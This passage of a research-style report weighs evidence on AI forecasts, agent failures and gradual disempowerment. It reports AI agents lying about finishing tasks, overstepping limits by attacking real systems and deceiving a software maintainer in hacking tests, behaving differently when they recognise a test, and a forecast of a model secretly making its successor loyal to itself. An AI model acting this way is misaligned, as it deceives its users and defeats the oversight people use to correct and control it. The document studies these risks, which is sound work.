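- 24 are in the predicted order;
- 3 are reversed;
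- 6 are undecided because neither milestone has happened;
- 2 are undecided because the dates are too vague;
- 1 does not count, because the scenario gave both milestones the same date.

Of the 27 decided pairs, 24 (89%) are in the right order. But 15 of those 24 pair something that has happened with one of the three superhuman milestones at the end, and anyone who thought superintelligence was harder to build than an unreliable shopping agent would have got those right. Of the other 12 pairs, 9 (75%) are in the right order, compared with about 6 from guessing.

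Even the 75% is weak evidence for the theory. The 12 pairs come from only six milestones, so one misplaced milestone can make several pairs wrong, as the hacking milestone does here. If AI had in fact sped up research by 50% before April 2026, the score would be 10 out of 12. People who reject the rest of the scenario also expected many of the same early steps, as the joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor showed.

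The three reversals also differ in how much they matter. Revenue reached $18 billion before SWE-bench scores reached 85%, but AI 2027 didn't claim that higher scores would cause the revenue. Hacking came before China's merger, but the merger wasn't supposed to help OpenBrain build Agent-2. Faster research was supposed to help, and a model with hacking skill similar to Agent-2's arrived before research had sped up as much as the scenario predicted. Only this last reversal counts against a causal link, and only modestly, because the scenario also says that training a model to code makes it a good hacker.

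A deeper problem is that the table combines events from several companies. The agents and the revenue come from OpenAI, and the hacking and the faster research come from Anthropic. *AI 2027* describes one company passing through every stage, with rivals three to nine months behind. In February the forecasters judged the real gap between the top American companies to be at most two months. The combined sequence may not match the history of any single company, just as average scores across bereaved people may not match those of any one person.

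### Who chose the predictions and who graded them

The forecasters wrote the predictions, chose which to grade and graded them, but they don't seem to have been lenient. They gave the lowest mark, about 17% of the predicted pace, to how much AI speeds up research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. They also conceded that one confirmed prediction, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

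Still, the grades depend partly on the grader's judgement. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from the autumn of 2025, found the scenario only about a month behind and every prediction for August essentially fulfilled. The forecasters later calculated that progress in 2025 had run at 65% of the predicted pace. The reviewer must have graded loosely, because the scenario predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% for mid-2025 and the best actual score was 74.5%.

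The tracker's maintainer uses AI agents to gather the evidence and approves each change of status alone. The maintainer was also impressed by the scenario from the start and wanted a record to show people who dismissed it. The ratings may still be right, but having a second person rate the same 53 predictions independently would show how much they depend on the rater.

The timing of events is probably better evidence for *AI 2027* than their order, because other forecasters disagreed with it about timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress. AI experts also underestimated it, and mainly the leaders of AI companies overestimated it. Events moved at 65% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so its forecast did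 well by comparison. This supports its view of how fast AI is improving, which is separate from its view of what will happen once AI can do all of AI research.

### A scorecard that says what would change it

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar argument. It predicts AI that can do an AI researcher's work by 2027, then an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, with the US government taking over the leading project along the way. A mid-2026 scorecard of eight of its predictions listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

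The three predictions on track concern models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded the essay's projections. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind and leave the US with a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading models.

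The scorecard's most useful feature is its stated conditions for changing a verdict, which prevent a grader from quietly deciding afterwards what should have counted. The "wrong" verdict, for example, would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. The tracker of *AI 2027* also lists what would change each status, and in February the forecasters named figures to watch, such as research running 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

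Like the others, however, the scorecard doesn't test whether events happen in the predicted order, because each condition concerns a single prediction. A condition about order would be easy to add. Aschenbrenner expects a government project in 2027 or 2028 and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, so a grader could record in advance what it would mean for the argument if either came first. The scorecard's creator also admits that concrete, numerical predictions are the easiest to grade. These are mostly about capabilities and money, whereas the essay's case for a government project depends on claims about strategy that are harder to score.

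### The stages that remain

None of this evidence covers the second half of *AI 2027*. No company has announced a superhuman coder, and the later milestones depend on what such a system could do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

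The scenario's most important claims about danger also come late. Agent-3 is dishonest when it can get away with it, but it does not plot against anyone. The plotting begins with Agent-4, which secretly designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. A company could automate all of its research exactly on schedule with models that never plot against it. The gradings so far have almost entirely measured the speed of research, which is a separate matter from the loyalty of the models.

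AI 2027 predicted that by about April 2027 leading models would stop reasoning in written English and instead use long strings of numbers that people cannot read, which would make a plot much harder to detect. It said that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In 2026 companies could still read at least some of their models' reasoning, as Google did in the training run where a penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its tricks.

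## Do minor failures of AI agents lead to loss of control?

AI agents now write code, answer email and manage servers, and they sometimes delete things, lie about their work or ignore instructions. Some researchers see these small failures as the start of a sequence that could end in loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Only the start of this sequence has happened, so the evidence can show at most whether small failures lead to somewhat larger ones.

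It is also unclear how one failure would lead to another. A model usually stays the same after its release, and many agents start each job with little memory of the last, so a mistake in one job rarely makes the next one go worse. A failure would need some other way to affect later ones. For example, a company might accidentally reward small deceptions in training and so make its next model more deceptive. Managers might get used to small failures and give agents more access. Or an agent stuck on a hard task might try more and more drastic methods during a single job.

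### Degrees of loss of control

On the severity scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, harm below about $1.4 billion counts as a deviation, the lowest category. The 12 scenarios behind the scale would cause between about $30 billion and $550 trillion in damage. Eight count as bounded loss of control and four as strict, so none is a deviation. Even the least harmful would cause about 20 times as much damage as the largest possible deviation. The scale leaves a wide gap between today's accidents and the imagined disasters, and it cannot be used to tell whether such accidents lead to disasters.

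The levels classify outcomes, not agents. An agent that deletes the wrong files might waste an afternoon of someone's time if it is working on a test computer, but cause billions of dollars in damage if it is working on the machines that run a power grid. The same mistake would be a deviation in the first case and bounded loss of control in the second, and the agent would not have passed through any levels in between.

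Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be a system with bad goals or an ordinary malfunction. An agent's first serious failure could then be a catastrophe, so their own account of how a disaster might happen does not depend on escalation either.

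### The accident triangle

The idea that small failures warn of large ones is older than AI. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle. Many concluded that preventing the small accidents at the bottom would also make the serious ones at the top rarer.

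Heinrich's data are doubtful. Nobody can check the figures because the original records are lost, and insurance files would rarely have mentioned accidents that hurt no one. When Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports in 1969, he found 10 minor injuries for each serious one, not the 29 that Heinrich reported.

The exact ratio matters less than whether small and serious accidents have the same causes, and often they do not. In the United States, transport accidents are the leading cause of death at work, while many non-fatal injuries are strains from lifting and similar effort. A company that teaches its staff to lift boxes properly may halve its injuries without preventing any deaths. Low injury rates can also give false reassurance. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury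 rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

The triangle works better for near misses of one kind. If two aircraft almost collide because a controller misheard a pilot, the same misunderstanding could cause a collision, and fixing it prevents both. So the triangle is useful for AI only if small and large failures have the same causes.

### Safeguards that wear away

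Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different explanation of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as controls keep it within certain limits, and accidents happen when those controls are too weak. Controls often weaken gradually, as people cut costs, get used to risks or forget to update a safeguard when the system changes.

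*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It examines each part of a simple control loop: the controller that makes decisions, the actuator that carries them out, the process under control, and the sensor that reports what happened. A fault in any of these parts can cause a loss of control, and so can the way they interact, even if every part works as intended.

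Suppose one in every 10,000 commands an agent issues is damaging, and an engineer who checks its work catches 99% of the damaging ones. One command in a million then does damage. After a quiet year, the engineer only skims the commands and catches half of the damaging ones. Now one command in 20,000 does damage, which is 50 times as many. The agent's error rate has not changed, so anyone who watched only that rate would have had no warning.

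Barrett and colleagues offer a method for finding such weaknesses but no evidence of how often those weaknesses cause accidents. Their framework also leaves out whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. Unlike a worn brake pad, a system with unintended goals may actively work against its safeguards.

### Reports of scheming on X

The largest collection of small failures comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only unintended, so many of their incidents do not meet that definition.

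The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI along with suspicious behaviour or an alarmed reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model scored these from 0 to 9, mainly on how good the evidence was, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted someone's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

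Of the 698 incidents, 668 scored 5 or 6, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to a widely used software project, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the code.

The number of incidents rose much faster than two other series that the researchers used for comparison.

| Series | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
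| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The comparison makes it unlikely that people were simply complaining more about AI. But neither series measures how much people used agents, and several popular agents and models came out during the study. If the agents' behaviour did not change, their use among people who post on X would have had to grow by about 50% a month to explain the whole rise, or by about 30% a month if people also became 1.7 times as likely to report an incident. Either rate seems possible for a new kind of product. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible explanations.

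Classification errors could inflate the total but probably not the trend. The researchers checked the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other. A check that small could not detect an error affecting one post in 500, which would produce about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895. But these errors would grow only as fast as the number of posts, so they cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise in reports.

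The rise is also in the number of incidents rather than their severity. Most did little harm or were easy to undo. In the most damaging failures, one agent deleted an organisation's whole online infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that misunderstood instructions or poor foresight may explain such cases better than a hidden goal. In many of the cases that looked most like scheming, agents lied about having finished a task, which usually did less damage. If carelessness causes the most damaging failures, agents could become more honest without causing fewer outages.

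Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to near misses in aviation, which reveal a problem before it causes a crash. The comparison holds for an agent that deletes a test database, since the same error could destroy a real one. It is weaker for an agent that invents test results, because nobody knows whether the cause of that behaviour would also lead an agent to resist being shut down.

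### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It lists cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR began it as part of a pilot study of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By June 2026 it contained 44 incidents:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do. These were the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating.
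- 21 came from Anthropic's published safety reports on its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and on deception. It found both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR also thinks agents were far from being able to sustain a "rogue deployment" (a copy of themselves running outside human control) against a serious effort to shut it down.

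The catalogue shows what agents have done, but not how often they do it or whether their failures are getting worse. METR picked its own 18 cases because they were interesting, and a company that publishes detailed safety reports will have more entries than one that publishes none. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

### Attacks on real targets during tests

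More serious incidents became known in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

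AISI's figures are unusually useful because they include the runs where nothing went wrong. The table combines them with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
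| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates do not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that the agent could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed.

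Part of AISI's explanation fits the safeguards view closely. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which tests had effects outside the test environment. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He added, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

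All of these events are still deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. They were worse than most of the incidents on X, but people contained them, and nothing suggests that they cost anywhere near $1.4 billion.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Small failures might lead to large ones. Alternatively, a single tendency, such as recklessness, might cause both, or large failures might happen mainly because safeguards have not kept up with what agents can do. Any of these could produce a record in which small failures come before large ones, partly because small failures are much more common, but the explanations make some different predictions.

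| Observation | Small failures lead to large ones | One tendency causes both | Safeguards fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures become more severe per run, with the same access and capabilities | Expected | Only if the tendency grows | Not expected |
| The same models have the most minor and the most major failures | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Training against minor failures alone also reduces major ones | Expected | Only if it weakens the tendency | Not expected |

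#### Severity per run

Nobody has measured whether failures are getting more severe per run. Neither the incidents on X nor METR's catalogue comes with a total number of runs, so they can't give a rate. Anthropic does have a total, but its rate depends heavily on which runs it includes. It eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious beyond its four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Its original search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five.

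The smallest of these denominators is the most informative because it excludes agents without internet access, which could not have attacked anyone on the internet. To see a trend, researchers would need such a figure for successive models with the same access.

Anthropic's comparison with its earlier reports is the best evidence of escalation. It had already seen milder forms of recklessness and of a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It described the new incidents as more severe cases of these problems rather than a new kind of failure. An escalation theory predicts this order. However, Anthropic looked for the milder cases after it knew about the severe ones, and an accidental internet connection made the severe ones possible.

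The models also don't seem to get steadily worse. In other AISI tests, Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage about twice as often as the older Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem.

Severity could also rise within a single run, and AISI reports that the agent in the worst case kept looking for new ways to solve its task. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. This is a rare example of one run directly affecting another, although the later agents may have overstepped anyway. Anthropic has a method that restarts a model from a chosen point in a transcript, changes what the model sees, and checks whether its behaviour changes. Researchers could use it to remove an agent's first small transgression and see whether the serious one still follows.

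#### The same models in minor and major events

Of the 21 incidents that METR took from Anthropic's reports, 13 involved Mythos Preview and 7 involved Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were later among the models that attacked real systems. This overlap may only show that Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures than other companies do.

Tests that give every model the same task are more reliable. In Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5 did unusually badly on measures of recklessness and biased reasoning, and was also the most likely to attack outsiders or leave its test environment. This supports a link between milder and more serious misbehaviour, though Anthropic chose what to measure after the incidents. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal a problem this severe, so even if the link is real, it did not provide advance warning in this case.

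Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, looked for such a link across 13 models from different companies. They used 29 tasks to measure three factors: motives that conflict with people's intentions, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the results:

score = motive × capability × evasion

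To test whether the score predicted serious failures, they ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful task without a monitor catching it. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because there were only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

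This is encouraging for anyone who wants an early warning, but some of the agreement comes from how the study was designed. Huang and colleagues designed every scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion that their score already measured. They also compared different models instead of following one over time, so a common tendency would explain the result as well as escalation would.

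Multiplying the scores also means that very different models can get the same overall score. A model that scores 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion gets 0.064, and so does a model that scores 0.4 on all three. The first would probably cause many more visible incidents because it is bad at hiding them. If Huang and colleagues are right to multiply, the number of visible incidents is a poor guide to the risk of something worse.

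#### Training minor failures away

The last prediction is the most important in practice. Removing precancerous lesions from the cervix prevented most of the cancers, which showed that the lesions led to cancer. If training agents to avoid small failures also prevented large ones, that would be similar evidence that small failures lead to large ones.

Newer models behave better. When Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also become less common in Anthropic's recent models, and the company found that more training in good behaviour reduces it. In this case, biased reasoning, the milder problem, declined along with severely harmful actions.

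Better training may not fully explain the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

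A model's statements about its situation are unreliable evidence in any case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

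Even a real improvement would not show that small failures lead to large ones. Anthropic's training was meant to improve behaviour in general, so it may have weakened a tendency that causes both. A better experiment would train a model against one minor failure, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done, and then test whether it also became less likely to attack outsiders. Fewer minor failures would not be evidence against a treacherous turn, since a model planning one would avoid them anyway.

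The companies and AISI have also changed their safeguards, which will make future incident counts harder to interpret. AISI is restricting internet access in its hacking exercises and adding live monitoring. Anthropic has hardened its test environments and believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If such attacks become rarer in 2027, either better training or better safeguards could explain the drop.

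## Is there evidence that people are gradually losing influence to AI?

People could lose control of their future even if every AI agent followed its instructions. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work and decisions to AI because each benefits. Eventually, people as a whole can no longer steer the institutions that govern their lives. Two sets of figures from 2026 look like early signs of this, but both have other possible explanations. One comes from a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, and the other shows a record low in American workers' share of income.

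### Why institutions might stop serving people

Voters and customers influence governments and companies directly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have a less visible influence because institutions need them. Even a dictator needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so can't neglect them all. AI could remove this need in three areas.

- **The economy.** AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them at little cost. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to faster rivals. As wages shrink, so does people's influence as customers.
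- **The state.** A government that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might not do.
- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology alive.

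Losing influence in one area may speed up losses in another. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying. Remedies may also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on them.

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which earns most of its income from oil or another resource. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is an exaggeration. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. However, Norway still needs its people's taxes and work, so it does not show what would happen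 in a country that needed neither.

Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People who lose their jobs or status may organise against AI, and the process could then stall, reverse or turn into open conflict. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the outcome of the US midterm elections in November 2026 depended partly on a backlash against AI's rapid expansion. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they expect competition to displace those who resist alone.

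### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential catastrophes that AI could cause. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with an imaginary 2040 in which convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals control household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

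This account ends with a sudden collapse, but gradual disempowerment does not require any collapse. The economy could keep growing while people's influence over it shrank.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar account into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will amount to a catastrophe. Each claim could be false even if the ones before it were true. For instance, AI might cause both disinformation and unemployment without either making the other worse. Bales does not say which harm has to come first.

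### What these accounts claim about order

Gradual disempowerment is closer to a continuum theory than a stage theory, because influence can decline by small degrees and the same competitive pressure drives the decline throughout. Relative disempowerment is a milder outcome than absolute disempowerment, and a society can reach the second without going through the first. Chin presents a stricter sequence, in which people adopt AI widely, then lose their jobs, and then cannot afford basic necessities.

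Three claims about order remain even in the looser versions.

1. Institutions come to need people less before they stop serving them. If a government cancelled elections while it still lived off taxes on wages, the cause would have to be something else.
2. In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes fragile before it collapses. Shocks of the same size, such as similar power cuts, should therefore do more damage as the years go by. But Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and does not say how fragile is too fragile, so a few good years would not refute the account.
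3. People lose influence that they could still win back before they lose it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the absence of any realistic way to restore it. A measure of how much influence people have today can show only the first.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how chatbots affect people's control over their own lives. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. At the time, two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

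They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into valuing jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that does not express their view.

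A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls what a patient knows and which drugs the patient can get. The doctor could abuse that power, but the patient may still benefit from the visit.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had written.

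| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

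The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. The column probably understates the harm, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The severe rates could be too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, random ratings would be that close about 63% of the time. Because severe conversations are rare, even a small share of errors could inflate their rate substantially. The rate for beliefs implies about 1,140 severe conversations. If the model rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would actually be harmless.

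The differences between topics are more reliable because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations.

### The rise in user feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and then declined towards the end of the period.

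The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, so the release cannot fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

Better models could raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential without any change in how people rely on them. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 450 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model prevents 300 of those mistakes and users then don't rate those conversations, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%.

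Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to earn high ratings might make the problem worse. But when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, their ratings were well below average.

### From conversations to societies

Sharma and colleagues suggest how their findings might relate to gradual disempowerment. Before AI replaces workers outright, they suggest, people who use AI will probably outcompete those who do not. If AI users let it make their value judgements, important work will increasingly reflect values that are not their own. This is plausible, but the study did not examine what people produced at work or whether it reflected their values.

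The study also leaves out most of what the theory describes. Its definition of disempowerment excludes a programmer who hands an entire job to Claude and gets good code. It also excludes someone who loses a skill, unless they need it to understand the world or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, a skill people can safely forget if they have GPS. But in Kulveit and colleagues' theory, people lose influence because AI does their work well.

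A single week of data also cannot show the order in which changes happen. Someone who asks Claude to make every decision may have started that week or a year earlier. The study found that distorted beliefs usually grew during a conversation, while reliance on Claude for value judgements and actions mostly stayed level. But the theory concerns changes over years. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and that other chatbots may differ from Claude.

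Repeating the study each December, with the same classifier and a random sample, would at least provide a trend free of the problems with user feedback. If researchers could also follow consenting users for a year, they could see whether people who ask for occasional advice come to rely on Claude for most decisions.

### Measures for whole societies

Testing for gradual disempowerment requires data about societies. The table lists four possible measures, but a change in any of them that fits the theory could have another cause.

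| Measure | What would count against the theory | What else could explain a movement that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | It holds steady or rises for years while AI does much more of the work | Older kinds of automation, weaker bargaining power, changes in accounting |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | It falls a long way, but governments remain as responsive to citizens as before | Tax reforms, an ageing population, a boom in profits |
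| Share of important decisions that a person reviews | It holds steady as AI use grows, and reviewers still catch most errors | More reliable AI, which needs less checking |
| A country's score on an index of democratic erosion | Scores fall no faster where people and governments use AI most | Wars, economic crises, ordinary politics |

#### Workers' share of income

American workers' share of income is the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This seems to support the theory, but most of the decline came before modern chatbots existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

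Economists disagree about why US workers' share of income has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind the gap between wages and profits largely predate the AI boom. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers (Reuters).

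The published figures also measure different things, so comparing them can mislead. The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses pay and benefits as a share of the whole country's income. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% comes from a third source. Much of the apparent drop from their 60% to the latest 49.6% could be a difference in definitions.

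Comparing industries would be more informative than watching the national figure. If workers' share fell by three points in industries that adopted AI heavily and by two points elsewhere, AI might explain the extra point but probably not the other two.

Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. Kulveit and colleagues present one simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so a few years of rising pay would not refute their argument. People could also keep their influence while wages fell if they owned shares in AI companies or voted for a fairer distribution of the profits.

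#### Tax revenue and human review

The tax measure could test the theory's claim that governments first rely less on taxes from wages and only then become less responsive to citizens. Researchers could measure responsiveness by how often governments adopt policies that most voters support. If responsiveness declined first, or declined equally in countries where reliance on wage taxes had not changed, the theory's explanation would be wrong.

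Nobody yet collects good data on human review of AI-assisted decisions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) proposes to track the percentage that people review, how often people override the AI, and how often an automated decision is later reversed, but leaves this tracking to future research.

The override rate would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose reviewers overrule 5% of an AI system's decisions one year and 1% the next. If the system's error rate has dropped from 5% to 1%, they may still be catching every mistake. If it is still 5%, they are missing at least four mistakes in five. A company could find out which by adding known errors to the decisions and counting how many the reviewers caught.

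#### An index of democratic erosion

A pilot index from 2026 shows how hard it is to combine such measures. It scores 27 countries on how well they could withstand a loss of democracy made worse by AI. Scores range from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. Each is an average across five areas: economic inequality, the information environment, conflict among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation.

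Only 29 of the index's 117 indicators concern AI. The other 88 describe the general health of a democracy, so the index largely measures how democratic a country already is. For example, a military coup would lower a country's score even if nobody there had ever used AI. The ten highest-ranked countries are all liberal democracies.

The ranking also depends on which average the index uses. Suppose one country scores 60 in two areas and another scores 90 and 35. An ordinary average puts the second country ahead, 62.5 to 60. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, puts it behind, 56 to 60, because it penalises uneven scores. New Zealand, which scores relatively poorly on polarisation, drops from 10th to 19th when the index uses a geometric mean.

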